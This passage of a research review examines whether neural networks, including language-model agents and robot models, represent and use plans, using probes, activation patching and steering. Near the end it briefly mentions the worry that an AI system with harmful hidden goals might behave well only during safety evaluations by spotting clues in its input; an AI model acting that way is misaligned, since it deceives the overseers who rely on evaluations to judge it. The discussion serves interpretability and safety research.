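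The map therefore affects the plan. As with the mouse and its cheese, the edit changes the network's representation of the maze but not its target. Adding a connection was also easier than removing one. In one of the models, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked, because that model failed on any input with more connections than its training examples had. Yet it could sometimes use extra connections if the researchers activated them internally, so its trouble with larger mazes must come partly from reading the longer text rather than from using the map.

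### Future steps in a block-stacking plan

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the planner rearranges piles of blocks into a given arrangement, moving one block at a time. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, fine-tuned two language models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, to fill in the blanks in such plans. The text supplied "pick-up" or "stack white on-top-of", and the model named the missing block or the table. On problems with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans without an error.

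Men and colleagues took 400 problems that a model had solved and trained probes to predict its later choices. At the first step, the best probe for the sixth step was right 51% of the time. Guessing among six colours would be right about 17% of the time, but that is too low a baseline. The last step puts a block in its final place, and the prompt describes the goal, so a probe could rule out many answers from that description alone. The 51% figure is also based on only 80 cases, the fifth of the problems set aside for testing.

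Men and colleagues then looked for causal evidence by hiding the blocks named in all earlier steps from the model's attention and revealing one step at a time. Revealing the second step, for example, raised the probability of the right answer at the sixth step by 0.24. They see this as proof that the model looks ahead. However, a model that never looked beyond its next move would also need the earlier steps, because they determine where the blocks are now. To test look-ahead, they would have had to alter the information about the sixth step that the probe found at the first step. Their evidence that the model looks ahead therefore comes only from probes.

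### Which actions are possible?

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, the most detailed study of written plans, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to write complete plans. Each training example contained a starting state, a goal and a list of valid actions leading from one to the other, all in a formal notation. The problems came from Blocksworld, with three to five blocks, and Logistics, a simplified delivery problem in which an aeroplane carries three or four packages between cities.

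On 166 new problems of each kind, the models reached the goal 99.2% of the time on average. Emami and colleagues wanted to know whether the models did this with a world model, by which the researchers mean an internal record of what is true in each state and which actions are possible there.

In Blocksworld, a planner may pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. With five blocks there are 50 conceivable actions, counting every pair that could be stacked or unstacked, and most of them are invalid at any moment. The training plans contained no invalid actions and gave the blocks' positions only at the start. To tell whether an action partway through a plan is valid, the model has to work out the current state from the starting state and the actions since.

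Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step, added every conceivable next action in turn and trained a probe to tell valid actions from invalid ones. The probe's F1 scores were close to 1 from the middle layers on. Gemma had already learned from vast amounts of text and code, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the ability came from fine-tuning.

Other probes tested for individual facts about the state that results from an action. They detected perfectly whether the hand was empty but did badly at detecting whether one block was on another. With five blocks, 20 of the 36 possible facts are about whether one block is on another. Emami and colleagues suggest that the difference may partly reflect how the probes were trained, because the hand is empty about half the time, while a particular block is seldom on another particular block. Still, the model needs information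 about which block is on which to determine whether it can unstack them. It may compute this only for the blocks in a candidate action, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

None of these results shows that the model uses the information. Emami and colleagues say they did not test for a causal link. They also examined only plans in which every action was valid, so we don't know what the activations look like when a plan starts to go wrong. A researcher could use steering to test for a causal link, by changing the activations for "the hand is empty" halfway through a plan and checking whether the next action changes to match.

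### Writing out the state after each action

Emami and colleagues also trained versions that write the full state after every action, which gives the model a record to consult. This made little difference to how well probes could detect valid actions, and it often made the plans worse. In Blocksworld, models trained on random walks reached the goal in 75% of cases instead of 97%, with large differences between training runs. In Logistics, they learned to follow the rules and describe the effects of actions, but not how to reach the goal. Only 3% of their plans got a state transition wrong and 97% contained no invalid action, but just 5% reached the goal.

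Longer texts take more training to learn. With extra random-walk data, the models that wrote out states reached 97% of goals on average. The earlier failures still show that predicting an action's effect and choosing actions that lead to a goal are separate abilities.

### Random walks and larger problems

The training plans came from three sources. The first was a conventional planning program, whose plans Emami and colleagues call optimal. The second was random walks, in which a program takes random valid actions and labels the final state as the goal. These walks often revisit states, so the third source was random walks that never repeat a state.

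Random actions were worth trying because earlier studies of board games and navigation had suggested that a network learns more about the rules from random valid moves than from good ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), for instance, compared models trained on the shortest taxi routes through New York, on noisy versions of those routes, and on random walks through the streets.

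In a second test of world models, Emami and colleagues ranked all conceivable next actions by the probability a model gave them. A model passed on a plan if every valid action ranked above every invalid one. The table shows the results for Blocksworld models that did not write out states, and their success on larger problems.

| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Ranking test passed, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
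|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without revisits | 99% | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

On familiar problems, models trained on plain random walks did clearly better in the ranking test. But we should expect a model trained on optimal plans to give almost no probability to actions that are valid but useless. Every model gave nearly all the probability to the action it went on to write, so the test mostly compares actions the models would hardly ever write. The probes could also separate valid from invalid actions in the models trained on optimal plans, so, as with Leela's policy, the output doesn't reliably show what the activations contain.

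The ranking also reverses on larger problems. Models trained on plain random walks reached no goals on problems with six or more blocks, even though 51% to 72% of their plans contained only valid actions. Removing the revisits helped a lot. Emami and colleagues conclude that training with wider coverage of the possible states generalises better. This is true compared with plain random walks, but not compared with optimal plans, which had a slightly higher average at every size, though their results also varied much more between training runs (59% plus or minus 27 points at six blocks, against 53% plus or minus 5).

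The probes still detected valid actions well on the larger problems, even in the models that never reached a goal. These scores again come only from plans without invalid actions, so they are probably inflated. Even so, a network can represent which actions are possible yet be unable to use that information to plan.

### Comparing routes or following a rule of thumb

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives small transformers problems with several routes and reconstructs how they solve them, which can show whether a network compares alternatives. The transformers receive a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and output only the next node rather than a full plan. The best of them store at each node the set of nodes reachable from it. If 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. These sets can double in size at every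 layer, so the search reaches much further than that of Brinkmann and colleagues' network, which climbs one edge per layer.

This is the closest any of these networks comes to evaluating alternatives, because it computes where a node leads even if the route won't go through it. It doesn't have to rank successful routes, though, because any node on a path to the goal counts as correct.

Whether a network learns such a procedure depends heavily on its training examples. In simple random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on them did badly when it was five steps away, even though the training data included a few such cases. Networks trained on carefully balanced examples were nearly perfect. A network trained on examples with up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more. Training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and using larger networks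 did not solve the problem.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a mathematical explanation for a related task, deciding whether two nodes are connected. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve it exactly when the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes, is at most 3^L. Training examples within this limit push the network towards the exact method, but too many examples beyond it can push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each node has.

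Much larger models also have a depth limit. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested models on graphs in which several equally long branches leave a central node. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the goal, without writing any intermediate steps. A small transformer learned to do this for branches of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B for up to five. GPT-5.4 managed seven when the prompt included examples. Models that failed had usually learned only to name any node next to the centre.

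Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single length, so it couldn't build up from easier cases. Brinkmann and colleagues' much smaller network was trained on trees with both short and long paths, which probably explains why it could climb five edges. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write the path back from the goal before answering, it solved branches of 20 steps after only 20 training updates. Each written step becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a text-producing network can use its own output as working memory. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) applies the same idea to trees, where a single-layer network can write out the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

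Experiments on the networks that find paths in trees and mazes give causal evidence that their routes depend on an internal representation of the problem. It is still unclear whether the same is true of the Gemma planners. Their probe scores suggest a partial model of Blocksworld, but their failures on problems with a few more blocks suggest that they also rely on patterns specific to the training problems. A test from the taxi-route work could help. It occasionally forces a legal turn that the model did not rank first, then checks whether the rest of the route is valid and reaches the destination. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that tests on these routes reveal impossible paths that are hard to detect from next-step accuracy alone. In Blocksworld, a model that had only learned familiar sequences should struggle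 after an unexpected but valid move, while one that tracked the blocks and the goal could plan again from the new state.

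## Language models acting in simulated environments

The Gemma planners wrote whole plans that nobody carried out. A language model becomes an agent when a program reads its output, performs the action described there and includes the result in the next prompt. Researchers have examined the activations of such agents in small simulated worlds, where they can compute the best action at every step and compare it with the model's action.

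### From a word to a move

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They showed the model a grid with one symbol per square: # for a wall, an underscore for an open square, G for the goal and A for the agent. They asked it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and to end its answer with a short record containing UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT.

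A program then looks up the word in that record. If the word is UP, the program moves the agent up one square unless a wall is in the way. The program writes the new grid into the next prompt, and the model starts again.

The word UP is text, just like "rabbit" in a couplet, and becomes a move only when the program interprets it. Unlike Leela, the model doesn't choose in a single forward pass. By the time it has finished reasoning, the action word has a probability close to 1, so that probability is a poor measure of how uncertain the choice was. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the policy by running the model ten times on each grid and counting how often it chose each move.

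### Errors and a useless key

The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the wall density from 0 (fully open) to 1 (a maze without loops). On the smallest grids, 97% of the model's moves were on a shortest route to the goal, compared with 79% on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100% in open grids to 67% in mazes. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because two of the four directions often shorten the route in an open grid, but only one does in a maze. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

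Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

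The pull towards the key seems real but small. Without the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, so the 75% figure covers few moves. Some of those moves would have led towards the key by chance, and the study doesn't report how many.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler explanation is that the model was following the prompt's instructions too closely, even in grids without a door. The prompt included an explanation of how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening a door. Removing that passage for the grids without a door would help to separate the two explanations.

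### A map in the activations

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues took activations from the last three tokens before the reasoning begins, which mark the end of the prompt and the start of the model's turn. They trained a probe to use these activations and a square's coordinates to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every square produces a map.

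A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. It found most goals and agents but also mislabelled neighbouring squares as goals or agents, and it often missed walls. Its best prediction of the agent's or goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

A linear probe scored only 39.1% on the 11 × 11 grids, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. The probe's design could also explain this result. Within one grid, the activations are the same for every square, so the squares differ only in their coordinates, and a linear probe gives those coordinates the same weights in every grid. It is therefore unlikely to put the goal at the top left of one grid and the bottom right of the next while also getting the walls right.

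Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, avoided this problem by giving a linear probe separate outputs for each square. Using the same model's activations, the probe correctly labelled 96% of squares as free, blocked or unknown, while always guessing the most common label for each position would have been right about 61% of the time. Their grids had only 25 squares and the prompt listed the known ones by coordinates, which must have made the task easier. Still, a linear probe can evidently recover a map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations.

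### Do the moves fit the map?

An agent with a wrong map can make a wrong move that would be sensible if the map were right. Arghal and colleagues therefore computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
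| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

They take the last column as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But shifting the agent or the goal by a square or two will make some wrong moves look right whatever the model represents. A fair baseline would shift them at random by the same distance. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right on the true grid at the smallest grid size and 61% at the largest, so the model can't be relying on the decoded map alone.

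The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but more moves also count as correct when there are more candidates.

Patching did not show that the model uses the map. The researchers paired 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. Replacing activations in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens where the probes had found the map. Patching all layers at once did change the move, at the grid tokens or just before the action word. This is to be expected, because patching the grid tokens in every layer amounts to giving the model the other grid, and patching just before the action word amounts to copying over the finished answer. In the maze network, by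 contrast, changing a single number was often enough to redirect the mouse.

### Plans before and after written reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves, once from activations before the reasoning and once from activations at the end of it. The probe predicted all ten moves simultaneously, so it could not use earlier moves to predict later ones, for instance by continuing in a straight line.

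The best probe predicted the next move in 41.5% of test runs from activations before the reasoning and in 66.5% from activations after it. The later activations were also better for predicting sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones were better for sequences of five or more. Predictions from the earlier activations got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and all of the first seven in 3.8%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the longer route towards the next action. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, which is consistent with this conclusion.

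A rough idea of the goal's direction could account for much of the apparent plan. Suppose a probe detects only that the goal is up and to the right, and picks one of these two directions at random for each move. In an open grid, it would match the next move half the time and the next five moves 3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing and the 7.3% reported. The test set had 300 runs, so 7.3% is at most 22 of them.

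Arghal and colleagues argue that their probe was not computing the route itself, because a larger probe did no better. This gives their claim some support, though overfitting can also make a larger probe do worse. The smallest probe's accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences, so a simple readout did not reveal a whole route.

The shift makes sense because the model needs information about the whole grid before it reasons, but afterwards it only has to write one word. Anything it worked out about the rest of the route is either in its written reasoning or no longer needed, because the next prompt will contain a fresh grid. The longer plan may therefore have moved into the text. Researchers could check this by comparing the routes mentioned in the reasoning with the moves that follow.

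### When does the decision form?

*Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations probed after a model has reasoned may contain information copied from the text it has just written. If the reasoning ends with "so I should go up", a probe that reads UP is not evidence of what the model had decided earlier. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that just before a model writes the name of an option, its activations must contain what it needs to write that name, even if it will go on to choose a different option.

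Probing a model before it starts reasoning avoids both problems. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. More than 90% of the time, the probe gave a higher score to a case that ended in a tool call than to one that didn't. This held for both models and both sets of questions. The signal weakened early in the reasoning but was almost perfect by the end. In over 80% of cases, the decision read before reasoning matched the one read at the end.

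The researchers then steered the models using the average difference between activations before one decision and activations before the other. At the highest strengths, this changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering. Steering with a comparable vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. When steered towards tool calls, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

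This shows that written reasoning can justify a choice that something else caused. It doesn't show that the models decide before they reason, because the vector stayed on while they wrote both the reasoning and the answer. The early probe may also be detecting how well the tools fit the request, which largely determines the right answer. *Why2Speak* found that the decision formed late in the reasoning of a different model. A decision that depends mostly on matching a request to a list of tools could well be detectable earlier than one that takes several steps to work out.

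### The better action, decodable but not chosen

To plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, an agent with a map of its environment must also evaluate where its actions lead. Luo and colleagues looked for such evaluations in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Their first environment is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent sees only the four adjacent squares. The prompt lists all the squares seen so far. The model writes the coordinates of the next square, which the program treats as a move. The models reached the goal in 13% to 58% of runs and often went back and forth between the same squares.

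Luo and colleagues defined a move's value as minus the number of steps still needed to reach the goal after that move, based on the map known so far and treating unknown squares as open. Suppose the agent is at [1,1], the goal is at [1,4], and the agent has just learned that [1,2], directly above it, is blocked. After a move left or right, four steps remain, so both moves have a value of −4. After a move down, six steps remain because the agent has to go around the obstacle, so the value is −6. Counting the squares to the goal while ignoring obstacles would give four for all three moves.

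The second environment, WebShop, simulates an online shop. The model receives a request, such as one for a media player below a certain price, and writes commands such as "click[buy now]". It gets a final reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches the request. Nobody can calculate the value of a click in advance, so Luo and colleagues estimated it by letting the model continue 40 times from each click and averaging the rewards.

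The researchers trained linear probes on activations recorded before the models wrote anything. The grid probe predicted the values of all four moves, and the shop probe predicted which of two product clicks had the higher value. The table compares the probes' predictions with the models' choices.

| Model | Grid: model wrong, probe right | Grid: model right, probe wrong | Shop: model wrong, probe right | Shop: model right, probe wrong |
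|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models often represent which action is better without using this information. Something similar happened in the forgotten chess puzzles, where Leela's layers favoured the winning move but its output did not.

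In the shop, the models chose the better product in only about half of the cases, which is no better than chance. But the researchers included every pair whose average rewards differed, even slightly, so some of the wrong choices may have reduced the reward only slightly. The probe's success shows that the differences were mostly systematic, but it doesn't show that they were large.

### Does the probe compute the value itself?

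The conclusion depends on whether the model has evaluated the moves or the probe does so from other information. The activations in the grid experiment contain nearly the whole known map, and the prompt gives the agent's position and the goal. A linear probe could give UP a high score when the goal is above the agent and subtract a large amount if the square above is blocked. Such a probe would often pick the best move even if the model had only the information needed to evaluate the four moves and had never evaluated or compared them.

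Luo and colleagues compared their grid probe with a rule that ignores obstacles. Beating that rule shows that the activations contain information about obstacles, which the map probe had already shown. A more demanding baseline would be a linear probe trained on the map, the agent's position and the goal, like the raw-board baseline that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. If that baseline did as well as the grid probe, we would not need to suppose that the model computes values.

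A further experiment makes that less likely. A linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted the distance to the goal from every square on the board, including squares where an obstacle forces a detour. Whether an obstacle lengthens a route depends on the goal and the starting square together, so its effect is hard to express as a sum of separate contributions. The predictions also improved in the middle and later layers, although the prompt contains all the necessary information from the start. So the model probably does part of the distance computation itself. These results don't show whether it does so in order to compare moves.

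In the shop, the alternative explanation is stronger. The probe may detect how well a product matches the request, which predicts the reward well. A baseline that counts shared words already did well. A model can detect this match without predicting what will happen after the click.

### Reading a value and changing a choice

If the models choose by these values, changing the values should change their choices. Luo and colleagues first shifted the activations along the probe's direction by the amount that should produce the desired change in value. This had little effect on the models' preferences. Larger shifts in the same direction changed preferences in some layers, but not consistently.

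They then learned a transformation from natural differences, which they call Natural Value Transport. For the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in the first and blocked in the second. For each pair, they recorded the change in the decoded values, Δv, and the change in the activations, Δh. They then looked for the matrix B that best satisfies

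Δh ≈ B Δv

To make a move look better by some amount, they multiply that amount by B and add the result to the activations.

Suppose blocking a square makes a route two steps longer and changes two activations by (4, 2). One extra step corresponds to a change of (2, 1). If the probe can read the distance from the first number alone, its direction is (1, 0), and steering with it leaves the second number unchanged. If the model's choice depends on the second number, steering with the probe will fail, but the learned transformation will work.

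The transformation worked more consistently, mainly in the later layers, and neither random vectors of the same length nor a scrambled version of the transformation reproduced the pattern. Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick the better action at each step and the transformation to push the model towards it. On 100 new grids, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In the shop, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

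Steering alone may not explain the gains in the grid. When a proposed move would have hit a known obstacle or left the board, the researchers also replaced it with the valid move that the probe scored highest.

It is also unclear what the transformation changes. Blocking a square affects both the values of moves and the model's representation of the square, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts may differ internally in more than value. The added vector could make the model respond as if a path were blocked, much as subtracting the cheese vector may only have hidden the cheese from the mouse.

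The edits were also large. By Luo and colleagues' definition, two moves from the same square can differ by at most two steps, because the agent can always get from one resulting square to the other in two. They set the edit strength to change the difference between two moves by 12.5 steps for the Qwen models and by four steps for GPT-OSS-20B. Four steps is just enough to turn the largest possible disadvantage into an equally large advantage.

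### A robot arm and two mugs

In these environments the model still outputs a word, whereas vision-language-action models, which control robots, receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, in a simulator. A small action head turns the activations of the model's last layer into eight consecutive movements without generating text. The instruction was to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right plate.

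The researchers paused the simulation at 404 points and tried 32 short sequences of movements from each. They trained a probe to predict how far each mug would move, given the activations and a sequence. It explained 90% to 98% of the variation in new episodes. A simpler probe, which assumed that a movement has the same effect in every situation, explained 80% to 95%.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activations encode what an action will do to the objects, but the probe may again be computing part of the answer. If the gripper is holding a mug, raising the arm by 5 centimetres raises the mug by 5 centimetres, and otherwise the mug stays where it is. The probe receives the arm's movement separately, so the activations need only contain a 1 for "holding the mug" or a 0 for "not holding it", which the probe can multiply by that movement.

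To steer the model, Jeong and colleagues calculated how a change in the activations would alter the movements that the action head produces, and from this how it would alter the probe's prediction. Steering along the resulting direction shifted the predicted quantity steadily the right way in 138 of 140 tests. Using the probe's direction without accounting for the action head recovered at most three quarters of the effect, and often much less. As in Luo and colleagues' study, the direction that best revealed a quantity was poorly suited to controlling it.

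The researchers then steered the arm for 2.4 seconds in one episode. Without steering, the arm ended 11.8 centimetres from the white mug. Steering it towards that mug reduced the distance to 9 centimetres, and steering it away increased the distance to 20. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug instead changed the arm's path, reducing its distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 centimetres, but the arm still headed for the white one.

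This does not show that the choice of object resists steering. The edit affected only the activations passed to the action head, after the rest of the network had processed the instruction and the images. It was also designed to change a distance over the next few movements, not the target. Similarly, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* had changed how fast or how high a robot arm moved.

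### Changing the object

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that an edit in an early layer can change which object a robot goes for. The researchers told a robot to put one object, such as an apple, in a basket while another, such as a banana, also lay on the table. At the token for "apple", they changed two or three features in that layer to resemble those for "banana". In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, the robot went for the other object every time and put it in the basket in 93% of trials.

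In separate tests of the first predicted movements, editing activations at two other places in the model also redirected the arm. Changing activations for parts of the image altered where the model seemed to locate each object, and changing them in a late layer, just before the action, altered the arm's target position. These models therefore have at least partly separate representations of what to look for, where things are and where to move.

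The edit to the noun comes close to the test that was missing for the maze mouse, which would have required a second object for the mouse to go to. The researchers placed the objects and the basket at random in each trial, and the robot still found and grasped the other object, so it must have perceived that object's position correctly. The edit changed the robot's target. But the target came from a word in the instruction, and the researchers edited the activations at that word, so the effect is close to that of asking for a banana instead.

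## Comparing the cases: what depends on the output channel

The table below lists the main networks from the earlier sections. "Causal" means changing activations changed the output in the predicted way. "Decoded" means a probe could read the information, but no experiment has shown that the network uses it.

| Network | Learned from | Output | Look-ahead | Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
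| Leela (chess) | Results of searches and games | Move probabilities | A later move affects the choice of the first | Not tested separately | Causal |
| Maze mouse | Reward | Moves | Not tested | Position of the cheese, perhaps only perceived | Causal |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (couplets) | Text, then tuning | Text | Rhyme word active before the line begins | Only a later word | Causal |
| Open language models (couplets, articles) | Text, often with tuning | Text | Usually a few words | A later word or sound | Causal at some positions, decoded at others |
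| Tree-path transformer | Example paths | Written path | Nodes leading back from the goal | Goal node, copied from the input | Causal |
| Maze-path transformers | Example paths | Written path | Not tested | Not tested | Causal for the map |
| Gemma planners | Example plans | Written plan | Possible next actions only | Not tested | Decoded |
| GPT-OSS-20B in grids | Text, then tuning | Word executed as a move | Coming moves, weakly | Position of the goal | Decoded |
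| Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agents (value study) | Text, then tuning | Text executed as a move or click | Value of each option | Not tested separately | Decoded, with partial success in steering |
| Robot models | Recorded demonstrations | Movements | Effects of the next few movements | Object named in the instruction | Causal |

"Not tested" marks a gap in the research and doesn't imply that an ability is missing. There is causal evidence of look-ahead in Leela, which chooses moves, and in Claude and the tree-path transformer, which only write text. A network therefore doesn't have to act to look ahead. The evidence is weakest for language models that act step by step, which are the systems most like current AI agents.

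### Executing the output or only reading it

A single forward pass does not depend on whether someone executes the network's output or only reads it. Likewise, Leela's activations do not depend on whether the engine plays the top-ranked move or uses the policy to guide a search.

Differences can build up over several passes, depending on what carries over from one to the next. The maze mouse has no memory, so only the next picture can carry a difference forward. The Sokoban agent has a memory, and when Bush and colleagues held it still for a few steps, the plan they decoded from its activations kept improving even though no action had changed the board. A language model adds each word it writes to its own input, whether or not anyone reads the text. If it writes a ten-step route in one reply, its inputs are the same whether a robot later follows the route or somebody deletes it, and they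 start to differ only when a result comes back from the world.

Seeing the result of each move can greatly affect how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model gets each step of a route right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will write a ten-step route without a mistake about 60% of the time. An agent that sees the new grid after every move can correct a wrong turn, so it may reach the goal more often with the same network. But acting can also make things worse in Sokoban, because one executed push can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a bad push in a written plan does no harm until someone carries it out.

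A network can respond to how people will use its output only if its input contains a clue, such as a note that its commands will run on a live server. Arghal and colleagues mention the worry that a system with harmful internal goals might behave well in a safety evaluation because this serves those goals. The system would need a clue of this kind to behave well only during evaluations. The evaluation would then differ from ordinary use in the input as well as in how people use the output.

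### One network, two requests

Asking a model for a plan and then for an action changes the input and therefore the activations. The two answers need not depend on the same plan just because they come from the same weights, since one set of weights can contain many separate mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that Qwen-3 models learn to plan for particular tasks. Even within a single answer, GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid became harder to decode after the model wrote out its reasoning.

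To find out whether a model uses the same internal plan when it writes and when it acts, researchers would have to train a probe on the model's activations while it writes a plan and test the probe while the model acts, or copy activations from one situation to the other. A limited search found no published experiment that does either.

*Plans Fade Fast* (2026) comes closest to comparing the two cases. It studies an agent that does household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The researchers interrupt the agent, ask for a step-by-step plan and let it continue, recording its activations before each later action. They then replay the same actions and observations without the plan in the prompt. This can show how a written plan affects activations while the agent acts. But the researchers did not record activations while the model wrote the plan, so they couldn't compare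 planning with acting. The replay also still contains thoughts that the agent wrote after planning, which may repeat parts of the plan. The researchers note that isolating the effect of the plan's content would require further controls, such as filler text of the same length and shuffled plans.

Agents also don't always do what they say they will. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this the plan declaration–execution gap. It can arise when a planner hands its plan to a separate executor that isn't forced to follow it. The paper distinguishes this gap from cases where the agent follows a plan that doesn't suit the task. The gap doesn't prove that the model has separate internal plans for writing and acting, because an agent may also change its plan after receiving new information.

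### A hypothetical transfer test

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers describe a grid to a model such as GPT-OSS-20B and end the prompt with either "Give the next move" or "Give the full route". The model has to answer without written reasoning, since it could otherwise work out the route again in its text. The researchers take activations only from tokens after the request. The grid tokens come before the request, so their activations are identical under both prompts, and any probe trained on them for one prompt would trivially work for the other.

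The researchers train a probe on full-route prompts to read which of the four corners contains the goal, then apply it unchanged to next-move prompts with new grids. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They train a second probe directly on next-move prompts. If the second probe succeeds and the first fails, the network encodes the goal's position for both kinds of prompt, but in different forms.

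For the patch, they need two grids. In grid A, the goal is in the top-left corner and the best first move is left. In grid B, the goal is in the top-right corner, and the walls are arranged so that the best first move is up. If the goal in grid A were in the top-right corner, the best first move there would be right. Moving up in grid A is possible but leads to a dead end. The researchers run the model on grid B with the full-route request and copy the part of the activations that the probe reads into a next-move run on grid A. The model's answer then shows what the patch carried:

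- "right" means that it carried the goal, which the model combined with the walls of grid A;
- "up" means that it merely carried the first move from grid B;
- "left" means that it had no effect on the choice.

The last result is informative only if the same kind of patch works within one request. Arghal and colleagues never changed GPT-OSS-20B's move by patching a single layer, so the researchers would first have to find a patch that carries the goal from one next-move run to another. If they did, the results would have these likely meanings:

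| Does the probe carry over? | Does the patch carry the goal over? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both requests use a shared representation of the goal |
| Yes | No | The information is present under both requests, but the model may not use it when acting |
| No | Yes | The probe misses a shared representation, or the patch works through an abnormal pathway |
| No | No | The two requests probably rely on different representations |

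The case in the second row can occur. In most of the models that Ma and Rui studied, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect.

Even if both the probe and the patch carried over, they would show only a shared goal in one task. To test for a shared plan, the researchers could probe for and patch the turn at the second junction instead of the goal's corner. The model needs that turn to write the full route but may not need it to choose the next move. They could also patch in the other direction, from a next-move run into a full-route run. The patch has changed the target of the whole route if the written route leads to the new corner, but only a single move if the route turns back towards the old corner after one step.

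### Training to act and training to write

The networks in the table learned to look ahead from the results of searches, example paths or ordinary text, so none of these training targets is necessary for look-ahead. This doesn't show that the target makes no difference, because no two networks in the table differ only in their training target. The maze mouse and the maze-path transformers come fairly close because they all deal with mazes, but they also differ in architecture and input format.

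Emami and colleagues trained all their planners to predict the text of plans, but the planners' success on larger problems depended heavily on where the example plans came from. A difference between a network that acts and one that writes might therefore come from their training data rather than the form of their output.

For a fair comparison, researchers could train three copies of one transformer on the same mazes. One copy would receive a reward for reaching the target, another would learn to imitate good moves, and a third would learn to write whole routes. Researchers could then compare copies that solve the mazes equally well. The copy that imitates moves matters because it differs from the first only in how it learns, and from the third mainly in what it outputs.

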